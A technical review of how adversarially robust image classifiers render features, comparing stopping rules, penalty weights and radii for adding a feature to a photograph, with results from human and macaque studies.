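Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) found in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* that equally robust networks can produce images that are not equally recognisable, so robustness alone does not explain the pictures. They adjusted random pixels to match the whole representation of a target photograph, then asked whether the result looked more like the target or the starting image. They made this comparison with the similarity measure LPIPS on 100 images per network, and three people judged results in a separate survey. All four networks in the table had the same adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

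| Network | Accuracy under attack | Closer to target, LPIPS | Closer to target, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 52.86% | 82.75% | 98.67% |
| ResNet18 | 50.92% | 63.25% | 96.00% |
| InceptionV3 | 51.02% | 23.25% | 82.00% |
| VGG16 | 48.36% | 0.25% | 38.83% |

The networks differ by less than five points in robustness, but their images look very different. Nanda and colleagues conclude that residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass it, do a lot to make the images recognisable. This doesn't hold in general, because on ImageNet the robust VGG16, which has no residual connections, scored slightly higher than the robust ResNets.

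Ordinary augmentations such as flips and colour changes also greatly helped an adversarially trained ResNet18, but even strong ones did not help standard networks. For much of training, the best results came from a network that learned without labels by matching different views of the same image, including adversarially altered ones.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. For each of 18 CIFAR-10 networks, they started from uniform noise and adjusted the image until the network gave a chosen class a probability above 90 per cent. A network with 43 per cent accuracy under attack still produced noise for all ten classes. One with 60 per cent accuracy produced a recognisable dog and horse, and one with 71 per cent produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer.

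They explain this by the number of dimensions that a class occupies. From the variances λ_j of the finished images along their principal directions, they computed

(Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

which counts the directions in which the images vary substantially. Photographs of one class gave about 10. A standard network's images gave about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and those of the most robust networks about 250 on average. The recognisable horse, dog and deer came from classes with between 80 and 140.

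Part of this pattern comes from the stopping rule. Uniform noise varies in all 3,072 directions, and a standard network reaches 90 per cent so close to the seed that its images are still mostly seed. A longer run on the 43 per cent network might have shown more. This may be why Aggarwal and colleagues, who made large changes to photographs, saw recognisable changes with much weaker networks. The experiment does show how far the image must move from the seed. For the classes with the fewest dimensions, the squared distance was about 600, more than the average of 512 between two random noise images. With a robust network, small changes to the image cannot produce the required increase, so the optimisation has to alter the image visibly, but the alteration may not resemble anything.

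Even in robust networks, a search can find images that match a target's representation but don't look like it. Nanda and colleagues repeated their matching test with an added term that pushed the image's appearance away from the target while its representation moved closer. The share of results that resembled the target fell to 3 per cent or less for the robust CIFAR-10 networks and to between 0.33 and 14 per cent for the robust ImageNet networks.

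## How does a feature emerge over the iterations, and what controls its prominence?

In a robust network, gradient ascent usually has to change an image visibly before a coordinate rises by much, so the images at intermediate steps, called iterates, are worth looking at. If a run starts from a photograph of a dog, an early iterate may still show the dog, with a little of the new feature on it. Feature addition uses the same procedure as feature visualisation but stops sooner and keeps such an iterate as its result, so the main decision is when to stop.

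### Gradual appearance in a photograph

In *Learning Perceptually-Aligned Representations via Adversarial Robustness*, the June 2019 version of the central paper, Engstrom and colleagues report that the feature appears gradually over the iterations, which allows control of its prominence. Their main examples are "stripes" and "red limbs". Each row of an appendix figure shows the images after 500 more iterations, so readers can compare the feature's strength between rows.

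Some of this gradualness would occur in any network. A step of length 1, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel value by less than one brightness level, so neighbouring iterates always look almost identical. The main finding is that many small changes add up to one recognisable pattern. This requires the gradients at successive iterates to keep pointing in roughly the same direction. If they kept turning, the same number of steps could produce a jumble of half-formed patterns, or hardly any change.

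How far 500 iterations can move an image depends on the step size. At the step size of 1 used for visualisation, 500 steps make a path of length 500, which is longer than the distance between the two most different images possible. Steady progress over several such rows would require shorter steps, or clipping and changes of direction that cancelled much of the movement.

Neither version of the paper measures prominence, whether by viewers' ratings or any other perceptual measure. Readers have to judge from the pictures how strongly the feature appears. The word "gradually" therefore describes what the researchers saw rather than a plotted curve.

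The feature spreads unevenly over the picture. *Robustness Beyond Security*, the researchers' blog post about the paper, notes that stripes appear mostly on animals and not on the background. This is likely because the gradient passes only through units that the photograph already activates, and an animal's body probably activates more of the units that lead to the stripe coordinate than a patch of sky does. The researchers chose the coordinates for these examples but took the photographs at random. They did not measure what share of the stripes fell on the animals.

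The blog post also describes runs that start from photographs the robust network had misclassified. The researchers raised the coordinate that contributed most to the wrong class. In one photograph an insect turned into a dog's eye, and in another an empty area became a dog's face. Here too the feature grew out of shapes already in the photograph. The researchers warn that such pictures show only what the network is sensitive to near that image, which may not be what caused the mistake.

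### Iterates from noise

Olah and colleagues had shown a similar sequence two years earlier. *Feature Visualization* opens with four iterates for unit 11 in a middle layer of GoogLeNet, taken at steps 0, 4, 48 and 2,048 of a run that starts from random noise. The widening gaps between these steps suggest that the image changes fastest at the start.

A run from noise has no original content to preserve, and stopping it at step 48 gives an unfinished picture of the feature. Stopping a run from a photograph at a comparable stage may give the mixture of photograph and feature that the user wants.

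GoogLeNet is also a standard network, so the sequence depends on regularisers. The article shows a second sequence without them, at steps 1, 32, 128, 256 and 2,048, in which high-frequency patterns come to dominate the image. A long run from noise needs much less regularisation with an adversarially trained network. *Backward Feature Correction* (2020) describes 2,000 gradient steps from a random 32-by-32-pixel image, using an adversarially trained ResNet-34. The only regulariser is weight decay with a factor of 0.003, which shrinks the pixel values slightly at each step.

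### The clipped objective

The June version also contains a formula that halts feature addition automatically. Engstrom and colleagues maximise the following quantity over δ:

R(x + δ)_i if R(x + δ)_i ≤ max_j R(x + δ)_j, and 0 otherwise

The aim is to raise coordinate i until it becomes the largest in the representation. Taken literally, however, the condition always holds. The maximum over j covers all 2,048 coordinates, including i, and no number can exceed the maximum of a set that contains it. A program that followed the formula to the letter would never reach the "otherwise" case. It would go on maximising R(x)_i for as many steps as the user allowed, which is ordinary feature visualisation. The formula does its job only if j leaves out i:

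R(x + δ)_i if R(x + δ)_i ≤ max_{j≠i} R(x + δ)_j, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the largest of the other coordinates is 3.0. While coordinate i is at 2.97, the objective equals R(x + δ)_i and has the usual gradient. The next step takes the coordinate to 3.02, and the objective drops to 0. It is also 0 for all images very close to this one, so its gradient with respect to every pixel is zero, as with a dead ReLU. MadryLab's code then adds zero to the image, so the image stops changing.

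When the image crosses the threshold, the objective falls from 2.97 to 0 and is flat from there on. The gradient depends only on how the objective changes near the current image, so beyond the threshold it is zero and doesn't move the image back. The coordinate therefore ends up the largest by a small margin, no more than one step's increase.

The final image depends on which iterate the software returns and which optimiser it uses. Under the clipped objective, every image in which coordinate i leads has the value 0. MadryLab's library returns the best iterate by default, so it would return an earlier image in which the coordinate is still just short of the lead. Adam moves the image along a running average of past gradients, so the image keeps changing after the gradient becomes zero. With Adam's usual averaging factor of 0.9, this leftover movement amounts to roughly nine more steps.

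### The stopping rule in the September revision

In the revised paper, Engstrom and colleagues drop the formula. They write that maximising the coordinate introduces the feature continuously, so it is possible to stop relatively early and preserve the content of the original image. As a heuristic, they stop as soon as the coordinate is larger than all the others:

```
while R(x)[i] <= max(R(x)[j] for j != i):
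    x = one gradient step on R(x)[i]
```

With plain gradient steps, this loop produces the same sequence of images as the corrected clipped objective. The wording "all the others" removes the ambiguity about j. Stopping explicitly also avoids the leftover movement that Adam causes. The clipped objective is more convenient for processing many photographs together, because each one stops changing on its own while the others continue.

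The two versions differ more in what they offer the user. In June, Engstrom and colleagues presented choosing among the iterates as a way to adjust prominence. In September, they presented early stopping as a way to keep the original content, and gave a rule that selects one image per photograph. The revised appendix accordingly drops the intermediate stages and alternates rows of original photographs with rows of finished results. The revised paper's list of optimisation settings covers visualisation and representation matching but not feature addition, so it does not show how many steps were used to produce the striped animals.

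The rule is rightly called a heuristic, since Engstrom and colleagues give no argument that a feature becomes clearly visible once its coordinate is the largest, or that the original content is still intact by then.

### One rule, two photographs

The rule can give different results for different photographs. In an example with invented numbers, coordinate i responds to stripes. It starts at 0.22 in photographs A and B and rises by 0.05 with each step of length 1. The largest other coordinate stays at 1.0 in photograph A and 3.0 in photograph B.

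In photograph A, coordinate i becomes the largest coordinate at step 16, when it reaches 1.02. In photograph B, it is still far below the largest at step 16 and becomes the largest only at step 56, with a value of 3.02.

Suppose each step changes every pixel value by the same amount, lightening the light stripes and darkening the dark ones. Each pixel value then shifts by 1/388 per step, so the difference between light and dark stripes grows by 2/388, or about 1.3 brightness levels out of 255. With the same coordinate, step size and stopping rule, the final difference is about 21 levels in photograph A, which might look like a faint overlay, and about 74 levels in photograph B, which would be hard to miss.

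This may sometimes be what the user wants. A high value elsewhere in the representation can mean that the photograph contains something the network detects strongly, and the added feature might need to be stronger to stand out beside it. The rule would then be adjusting the feature's strength to suit the rest of the photograph. But this is only a possibility until someone compares the rule's stopping points with what viewers see.

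The example also assumes that the other coordinates stay constant, but they can change. Suppose the largest other coordinate in photograph B responds to a dog's face, and falls by 0.02 per step as the stripes cover the face. Coordinate i then becomes the largest at step 40, with 2.22 against 2.20. This happens sooner partly because the face is disappearing. The rule does not separate growth in the feature from loss of the original content, so a run can end after some of the damage the rule is meant to prevent.

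The opposite problem occurs when another coordinate also responds to stripes. If that coordinate starts at 1.0 and rises by 0.05 per step, coordinate i never becomes the largest. The run then continues until it reaches the step limit or the image can change no further, and by then the dog may no longer be visible. If coordinate i is already the largest in the original photograph, the run ends before the first step and the photograph is unchanged.

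### Step count, target value and radius

A user could instead stop after a fixed number of steps, or when the coordinate reaches a target value. Like the leading-coordinate rule, both methods only determine which iterate is kept from the same path. For a single photograph and coordinate, someone who looks at the iterates can get the same picture with any of the three. The choice between them matters when one setting has to work for many photographs and nobody checks the iterates.

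The table adds photograph C to the invented example. The largest other coordinate in photograph C is 1.0, as in photograph A, but its stripe coordinate rises half as fast, by 0.025 per step. Each cell gives the stopping step and the difference between light and dark stripes, measured in brightness levels.

| Stopping rule | Photograph A | Photograph B | Photograph C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 30 steps | 30 steps, 39 levels | 30 steps, 39 levels | 30 steps, 39 levels |
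| Coordinate reaches 1.5 | 26 steps, 34 levels | 26 steps, 34 levels | 52 steps, 68 levels |
| Coordinate takes the lead | 16 steps, 21 levels | 56 steps, 74 levels | 32 steps, 42 levels |

The fixed step count looks best here only because the example assumes that every step adds the same amount of stripe. In a real photograph, some of each step goes into details that viewers don't notice, and successive steps partly cancel out. The step count fixes the amount of computation and, together with the step size, the maximum length of the path. It doesn't fix how far the image ends up from the original or how much of the change is visible.

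When the steps are small and the gradient is scaled, step count and step size are interchangeable, so 100 steps of length 0.5 follow nearly the same path as 50 steps of length 1. This breaks down for large steps, because the gradient at the start of a step no longer describes the coordinate at the end of it. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) used 500 steps of length 1 to amplify features in photographs and find out what the coordinates of a robust ResNet-50 respond to. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) used the same procedure for a similar purpose, but with 25 steps of length 40.

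A step of length 40, spread evenly across the image, shifts each pixel value by about 26 brightness levels. Under the leading-coordinate rule, photograph A would need one such step and photograph B two, if the example's linear increase still held. Photograph A would then have moved by 40 instead of the 16 it needed, and photograph B by 80 instead of 56. With steps this large, a user who wants a faint feature may not find a suitable iterate, because even the first has changed too much.

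Neither team needed the added feature to be faint. Singla and colleagues started from the photographs that already activated the coordinate most, and used amplification to determine what it responded to. For one coordinate, heatmaps had highlighted a monkey's body in one photograph, its tail in another and its face in a third. The amplified images emphasised the limbs and tail. The coordinate might already be the largest in photographs like these, and the leading-coordinate rule would then have left them unchanged.

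Images optimised to the same target value have the same R(x)_i, but they can still look different. The coordinate is an average over 49 grid positions, so a value of 1.0 can come from a response of 1 at every position or from a response of 49 at one position and 0 at the rest. The first image might have a faint texture all over, and the second an intense patch in a corner. The amount of change also depends on the starting value. A photograph that starts at 1.4 needs hardly any change to reach 1.5, so a fixed increase over the starting value may be a better target when the aim is to add the same amount of the feature to each image.

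The target may also be unreachable. Near a local maximum, steps of fixed length overshoot the peak and the coordinate stops rising. Clipping also limits the stripes, which cannot become stronger once the light ones are at 1 and the dark ones at 0. A program that stops only at the target would then run forever, so it also needs a maximum number of steps. The visible feature can reach its limit before the coordinate does, because small changes elsewhere in the image may still raise the coordinate.

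Unlike these stopping rules, the radius can change the path the image takes. It has no effect until the image reaches it. After that, any step that would leave the permitted region is pulled back, and the image moves along the boundary towards a higher value of the coordinate. Stopping at distance 20 therefore generally gives a different image from running many steps with a radius of 20, although both images have changed by the same amount. The two methods give the same image if the gradient is the same everywhere and no clipping occurs, because the first step then already takes the best direction.

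In the studies by Singla and colleagues and by Singla and Feizi, the step count, the step size and the permitted range of pixel values limited how much the image could change. Singla and colleagues describe the radius as the setting that controls this, but both studies set it to 500, which is too large to limit anything in an image of this size.

A related experiment suggests that reducing the radius can control a feature's prominence. When Engstrom and colleagues matched whole representations within a small radius, the match was poor, yet some prominent features of the target still appeared. The experiment changed all the coordinates at once, so it is only indirect evidence about adding a single feature.

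The same radius can still allow very different visible changes. A change of L2 length 10 shifts each pixel value by about 7 brightness levels if it is spread evenly over the whole image, and by about 46 levels if it is spread evenly over only a patch of 32 by 32 pixels. A fixed radius would therefore tend to make a feature that covers the whole image fainter than one that occupies a small area.

### Coordinates on different scales

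The leading-coordinate rule compares the raw values of different coordinates, which makes sense only if they share a scale. The classifier's output doesn't require a shared scale. If coordinate i were twice as large for every image and its final-layer weights were half as large, every class score would stay the same, but coordinate i would overtake the others much sooner. The rule's stopping point therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

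Results from Singla and colleagues hint that the scales do differ in practice. They used coordinates of the robust ResNet-50 to predict when a classifier fails, and looked for a cut-off value for each coordinate. For images of hogs, failures were more common when a coordinate they labelled "pinkish animal" was below 0.058. For images the network classified as king crabs, failures were more common when a coordinate for crab tentacles was below 2.90, which is 50 times the first cut-off.

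The cut-offs also depend on the images under study, so they don't show that the scales differ by a factor of 50. In analyses of two different classifiers, the coordinate that Singla and colleagues labelled "dog nose" had a cut-off of 0.29 for images classified as French bulldogs and 1.65 for images classified as boxers. Even so, a coordinate that rarely exceeds 0.1 in photographs would have to rise far above its normal range to overtake one that is often near 3. Its feature could cover the whole picture before the rule stopped the run.

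One remedy is to divide each coordinate by a typical high value, such as the value it exceeds in only 1 per cent of test photographs, and compare the results. This would remove the arbitrary units from both the leading-coordinate rule and the target value. It would not make two features equally visible, since a change of colour across a whole animal and a small change in its ear shape could have the same scaled value.

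### Early stopping in a standard network

All of these controls depend on the path containing images in which the feature is partly visible. In a standard network it usually doesn't, because the coordinate rises too quickly for its value to indicate how the image looks. Suppose each of the 150,528 entries of the input gradient has magnitude 0.01. The gradient then has length 3.9, so a step of length 1 raises the coordinate by about 3.9 if the linear approximation holds. In photograph B, that would take the coordinate from 0.22 to about 4.1, well above its closest rival's 3.0. The rule would stop the run after one step, with each pixel value changed by about two thirds of a brightness level.

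The stopping rule would have worked as designed, since coordinate i is the largest, but the result would look like the original photograph. A target value of 1.5 would end the run at the same step. A smaller step size would only split the same invisible change into more steps.

Observations of real networks are consistent with this. When Singla and colleagues maximised coordinates of a standard network, they got noisy images with changes that people could not see. Across five classes, they found a robust network's images much easier to interpret, though they relied on their own judgement and did not test viewers. Goodwin and colleagues saw the same contrast with large adversarial changes, which push a photograph towards another class instead of raising one coordinate. The photographs altered using their standard network were almost indistinguishable from the originals, while those from the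 robust networks resembled the target class.

Running more iterations does not solve the problem, because high-frequency patterns then dominate the image. A user who starts from a photograph and steps through the iterations therefore sees no change at first, then increasing noise, and may never reach an image that shows both the original content and a clear new feature.

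## How else can a feature be added to a photograph in a chosen amount?

Where stopping rules fail, as in a standard network, the alternative is to change the path the image takes during optimisation by subtracting from the objective a penalty for moving away from the photograph. *Feature Accentuation* (Hamblin, Fel and colleagues, 2024) combined such a penalty with regularisers and produced visible, localised changes using networks without adversarial training.

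### Feature accentuation

The method starts from a photograph x₀ and follows the objective

maximise E_τ[ s(τ(x)) − λ · ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖₂ ] over z, where x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

Here s is the activation of the chosen feature, which can be a class logit, a channel, a single neuron or a weighted combination of units. The function h gives the activations of one layer, usually an early one, and λ sets how much the distance in that layer counts. As in the weighted Fourier method, the program optimises wave strengths z, starting from the z that reproduces the photograph, and the weights w slow the growth of fine detail.

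At every step the program averages the objective over 16 random transformations τ. In the main experiments, each transformation was a crop of between 5 and 99 per cent of the image's size, with a little random noise added. Each run lasted 100 steps of Adam. The program applies each transformation to both the changing image and the original. Otherwise the penalty would compare two different crops and be large even if the image hadn't changed.

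Hamblin and colleagues compared several settings by eye. Small crops sharpened the added detail, but using only small crops scattered tiny hallucinated objects over the picture. Optimising raw pixels produced adversarial noise. MACO, with the magnitudes fixed at those of the photograph, gave slightly noisier images with lower contrast than the Fourier method. A learning rate that works when starting from noise can be too large when starting from a photograph, because the first few steps may move the image so far from the photograph that it never returns.

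### What λ controls

The objective subtracts the penalty weight, λ, for each unit of distance that the early-layer activations move. Suppose that moving them by a distance t raises the feature's activation by 10(1 − e^−t), so that each further unit adds less than the one before. The objective is then highest where the rate of increase has fallen to λ per unit of distance, which is at t = ln(10/λ).

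| λ | Distance moved | Increase in activation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 5 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 9.9 |

So the same λ can produce different amounts of the feature in different photographs. In a photograph where the activation rises twice as fast, a λ of 1 would allow a distance of 3.0 instead of 2.3.

The first row shows a threshold. Because the penalty is proportional to the distance, not its square, it grows at rate λ from the first change. If no small change raises the activation by more than λ per unit of distance, the best nearby image is the photograph itself. A squared penalty would start growing at a rate of zero, so some small change would almost always raise the activation by more than the penalty.

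Hamblin and colleagues saw this pattern in practice. Above a certain λ, the result was indistinguishable from the photograph, and below another value, reducing λ further made no visible difference. Between the two values, in what they call the sensitive region, the image changed gradually. They tested 50 random photographs in two networks, raising each photograph's second-highest class logit at many values of λ. The sensitive region differed between the networks but varied little between photographs, so a user could find a suitable λ once for each network and layer and reuse it.

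That is more than anyone has shown for the stopping rules, but it does not show that the method adds a fixed visible amount of the feature. The comparison rescaled each photograph's distances to run from 0 to 1, which hides any differences in how far the images moved. The link between distance and appearance is supported by only one example, an iguana turning into a terrapin.

### Which layer should measure the distance?

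Hamblin and colleagues found that measuring distance in pixels spread faint patterns over the whole image, including the background. They attribute this to pixel distance ignoring how neighbouring pixels relate to each other. For example, two plain grey images with values 0.50 and 0.52 are 7.8 apart at the usual image size, while an image with fine stripes that alternate between those values is only 5.5 from each. The striped image therefore lies between the other two by pixel distance, although a viewer would see it as the one that differs. Early layers contain edge detectors, which respond to the stripes but to neither plain image, so measuring distance in such a layer penalises faint patterns.

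Measuring distance in a very late layer causes the opposite problem. Late layers discard much of the photograph's detail, so the image can change a great deal with little increase in the penalty, and hallucinated objects appear. Early intermediate layers gave the best results, with changes concentrated on parts of the photograph that already activated the feature. For four other networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-18, the researchers used the layer closest to a quarter of the network's depth and set λ separately for each network.

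### Masking the result

An accentuated image can suggest that a feature was in the photograph when it wasn't. When Hamblin and colleagues raised the "school bus" logit starting from a photograph of an iguana, the picture changed considerably, although school bus was among the classes that the iguana most inhibited. Conversely, a photograph that already shows the feature perfectly is at a local maximum and hardly changes, so a viewer could wrongly conclude that the feature is absent.

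To fix this, Hamblin and colleagues show the change only where an attribution map, a heatmap of the regions that contribute to the activation, has high values. Heatmap software usually scales each map to its own range, so even a photograph without the feature gets a bright spot somewhere. They instead scale each map against the maps of many photographs. The user picks two percentiles of all the attribution values. Regions below the lower one keep the original pixels, regions above the upper one show the accentuated pixels, and regions in between show a blend. If the two percentiles correspond to values of 0.2 and 0.8, a region with value 0.5 is half original and half accentuated.

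This adds a second control on prominence, separate from λ. The published picture is therefore no longer the image the program optimised, and the feature's activation may be different in it.

### Do accentuated images help people?

Hamblin and colleagues tested whether the images help people predict a network's responses. They picked 50 random units in a middle layer of GoogLeNet. For each unit, they took the thousand image patches that activated it most strongly and chose as the target the one least like the unit's top example. Participants chose which of two other patches, both similar to the target, would activate the unit more. The wrong answer did not activate it at all. One group saw the accentuated target as an explanation, one saw the unit's top example from the dataset, and one saw no explanation.

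| Explanation | Participants | Mean accuracy ± standard error | Units where it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 50.3 ± 5.05% | 17 |
| Top dataset example | 97 | 55.9 ± 5.04% | 14 |
| Accentuated image | 98 | 58.4 ± 4.98% | 22 |

(The three groups add up to 293, but the paper gives a total of 298.)

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so even the best group did only modestly better than chance. Hamblin and colleagues report a significant advantage for accentuation (p = 0.021, two-sample t-test) but do not state which groups they compared. Accentuation beat dataset examples by 2.5 points and no explanation by 8.1. With standard errors of about 5 points, neither gap would give a p-value that low, so the test must have used a different measure of variation. The dataset examples were also at a disadvantage, because the targets were chosen so that each example was unlike the patch it had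 to explain. The experiment gives weak support for accentuation, and only for unusual activations. It used a single λ of 0.1, so it cannot show how strong the added feature should be.

### Amplifying what a robust network already responds to

Adversarially trained networks need none of this machinery, and Santurkar and colleagues used one to inspect individual decisions in the first version of their paper. For a photograph that the network assigns to class c, they rank the coordinates by

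R(x)_i · W_ic

which is exactly what coordinate i adds to the score of class c. They then amplify the top-ranked coordinates with 60 steps of length 1 and a radius of 40. The steps could cover 60, so this radius can take effect, unlike the 1,000 in their visualisations. In one misclassified photograph, the heads of two fish became the two eyes of a frog and a reed became its mouth.

It is unclear which objective produced these pictures. The text refers to plain maximisation, but a figure caption refers to the clipped objective. The clipped objective would have left a photograph unchanged if its top-ranked coordinate was already the largest.

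The ranking also has a weakness when used to explain a mistake, because it measures what a coordinate adds to the wrong class's score, not to that class's lead over the right one. Suppose the network calls a monkey a dog. One coordinate has the value 2.0, with weights of 1.5 for "dog" and 1.4 for "monkey", so it adds 3.0 to the dog score but only 0.2 to the dog's lead. Another has the value 1.0, with weights of 0.8 for "dog" and −0.6 for "monkey", so it adds 0.8 to the dog score but 1.4 to the lead. The ranking selects the first coordinate, though the second contributed far more to the error.

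Hamblin and colleagues made similar pictures from standard networks by accentuating the logit of the class that the network had wrongly predicted. In a photograph of a barber shop that the network had labelled as a truck, a wrinkled curtain became the side of the truck.

### The feature attack in *Salient ImageNet*

Singla and Feizi applied amplification on a much larger scale to find which coordinates of a robust ResNet-50 respond to things that merely accompany an object. They call such features "spurious" and call features that belong to the object "core". For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they averaged R(x)_i over the training photographs that the network assigned to the class, multiplied each average by the class weight, and kept the five coordinates with the largest products. This gave 1,160 class-coordinate pairs.

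For each pair, five crowd workers saw the five photographs of the predicted class that activated the coordinate most, a heatmap for each, and the same photographs after a "feature attack" (the large-step amplification described earlier). The workers judged whether the coordinate responded mainly to the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority decided. In a first trial, the question defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the label. This wording led workers to call a dog's limbs spurious, because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisable.

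The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs spurious, and these came from 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five coordinates were spurious. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) later extended the annotation to all 1,000 classes and found 630 of the 5,000 pairs spurious. The same coordinate can have different labels for different classes. One that responds to flowers is core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly".

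These results are limited evidence of how useful the amplified images are, because Singla and Feizi told workers to rely on the heatmaps and to consult the amplified images only if the heatmaps were unclear. In the reasons workers gave for their answers, "highlighted", which referred to the heatmaps, appeared more than 1,200 times and "amplified" appeared 29 times. The amplified images can still settle ambiguous cases. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the feature attack strengthened the wires.

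The annotations also hold for other networks. Singla and Feizi added noise to the regions that the coordinates highlight and measured the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50. On training photographs of the class "drake", accuracy was 95.4 per cent before noise was added. Noise over any one of the spurious features, such as water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise over a core feature, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6.

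Moayeri and colleagues also used the coordinate to score unaltered photographs. For each of a class's spurious coordinates, they subtract the mean over the class and divide by the standard deviation, then average the results. Sorting otter photographs by this score puts otters in water at one end and otters on land at the other. Measuring the amount of an added feature in standard deviations would be another way to put coordinates on a common scale.

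### Painting a region and blending two photographs

*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* contains a way to choose where a feature goes. The user marks a region with a mask m, which is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and the program solves

maximise R(x′)_i − λ · ‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖ over x′

The penalty counts only changes outside the masked region, so λ limits changes to the surroundings but not the strength of the feature inside the mask. The feature's strength there still depends on the steps and the radius. Successive runs with different coordinates and masks can paint grass in one part of a photograph and sky in another.

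Blending gives direct control over an amount, though of a whole photograph's content instead of one feature. Santurkar and colleagues take two photographs, x₀ and x₁, and search for an image x that minimises

‖λ · R(x₀) + (1 − λ) · R(x₁) − R(x)‖₂

for λ in equal steps from 0 to 1. With a robust network the images in between look like plausible mixtures, whereas averaging the pixels gives two ghostly overlaid pictures. With a standard network the results look much like that overlay. In principle, a program could use the same kind of target for a single feature, by asking for the photograph's own representation with one coordinate set to a chosen value. This would also discourage the side effects on the other 2,047 coordinates that plain maximisation ignores.

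### Counterfactuals within a radius

A visual counterfactual is an altered photograph that shows how the original would have to change for a network to assign it to another class. The norm-bounded kind limits the size of the change:

maximise the probability of class y at x₀ + δ, subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

This is also the definition of a targeted adversarial attack. According to Hamblin and colleagues, earlier researchers had produced convincing counterfactuals only by using adversarially trained networks or guidance from a separate generative model.

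For robust networks, the radius controls the amount only if it is within reach of the steps and small compared with the distance between ordinary photographs, which is about 130 for ImageNet. The table lists some published settings for 224-by-224 images, all but the first two from the image synthesis paper.

| Use | Radius | Steps | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision inspection | 40 | 60 of length 1 | 60 |
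| Human test described below, largest radius | 50 | 2,000 of length 2 | 4,000 |
| Generating ImageNet classes | 40 | 60 of length 1 | 60 |
| Turning one ImageNet class into another | 60 | 80 of length 1 | 80 |
| Turning horses into zebras | 60 | 80 of length 0.5 | 40 |
| Changing the class on Restricted ImageNet | 300 | 500 of length 1 | 500 |

For the horses, the path is shorter than the radius, so the number of steps determines how much of the feature is added. A radius of 300 would allow changes large enough to replace the photograph entirely.

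What changes in the photograph depends on what the classifier has learned. The zebra results came from a network adversarially trained against L2 changes. A version trained against changes limited separately for each pixel value had apparently learned to associate horses with blue sky, and turning zebras into horses did not work as expected.

A classifier's confidence in the resulting image is also a poor measure of how it looks. The Inception Score rewards confident classification by another network. The images generated for ImageNet classes scored 259.0, higher than the 233.1 of BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. But their FID, where lower is better, was 36.0, worse than BigGAN's 7.4. The researchers suggest that their images are in effect adversarial examples, which tend to fool other networks too.

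### Measuring the effect on people

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) measured how people's category choices varied with the size of the change to a photograph, rather than judging the effect by eye. It used a standard ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained ones to make norm-bounded counterfactuals of photographs from Restricted ImageNet, at radii between 0.1 and 50. The number and size of the steps were large enough for every image to reach its radius. The 119 online participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and then picked one of the nine animal categories.

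The main results are for a radius of 30, which would shift each pixel value by about 20 brightness levels if spread evenly. With a network trained at a radius of 3, changes that pushed a photograph away from its own class led people to choose another category about 90 per cent of the time. Changes towards a chosen class led them to pick that class 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Changes made with the standard network had almost no effect, nor did mixing in part of a real photograph of the target class within the same radius. Random changes of the same size also had little effect, producing 13.4 per cent errors, compared with 11.6 per cent on unaltered photographs, according to the supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*.

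For a robust network, the radius controls what people see, and the effect is gradual. The share of people choosing the target class passed 10 per cent at a radius of about 9 for the network trained at a radius of 3, and at about 11 for the one trained at 10. The network trained at a radius of 1 was much less effective. People were also less sensitive than a separately trained robust network, needing about twice the change for the same rate of disruption.

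The experiment measured which category people chose, not how prominent the added feature looked, and the two can differ. When the starting image was uniform noise, people chose the target class 70 per cent of the time, more often than with photographs, yet for some classes the images were often unconvincing. With nine options, a faint hint of a dog may be enough to make "dog" the best answer. The curves are also averages, and some images had answers from only two people, so they can't show which radius a particular photograph needs. Each change also raised a class score, which mixes many coordinates. To calibrate a single coordinate, researchers would have to show people stripes at several strengths and ask how striped the animal looks.

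### Measuring the effect on neurons

Brain recordings are another measure that doesn't depend on the researchers' own eyes. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, tested graded accentuation on macaques. They recorded from face-selective areas of the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing, while a monkey looked at 800 photographs. For each recording site, they fitted a weighted sum of a network's units to predict the neural response, then used that sum as the feature to accentuate. They made a series of 11 images from each of ten photographs, with predicted responses ranging in regular steps from below the original's to above it, and showed them to the monkey the next day.

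They did this with a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one. The two had predicted the responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. The table gives the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, averaged over five sites per monkey.

| Network | First monkey | Second monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.855 | 0.711 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0.470 | 0.308 |

The regularisers in feature accentuation thus make a standard network's images look natural, but they don't give the same graded control as adversarial training. By eye, the robust network's images emphasised whole face contours, while the standard network's emphasised textures such as hair and fur. A high correlation means that the responses rose in step with the predictions, but not necessarily by the predicted amount.

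Related studies in people have used brain scans, which measure the combined activity of many neurons in small volumes called voxels. Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) accentuated photographs to show which content in a scene drives different groups of voxels. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, started from noise and ran 2,500 steps to maximise the predicted response of whole brain regions. In each of two participants, four of five regions responded more to images made for them than to images made for other regions, though not all the differences were significant. The study tested only the finished images, so its results help to assess whether the maximum is right but not whether the steps towards it are.

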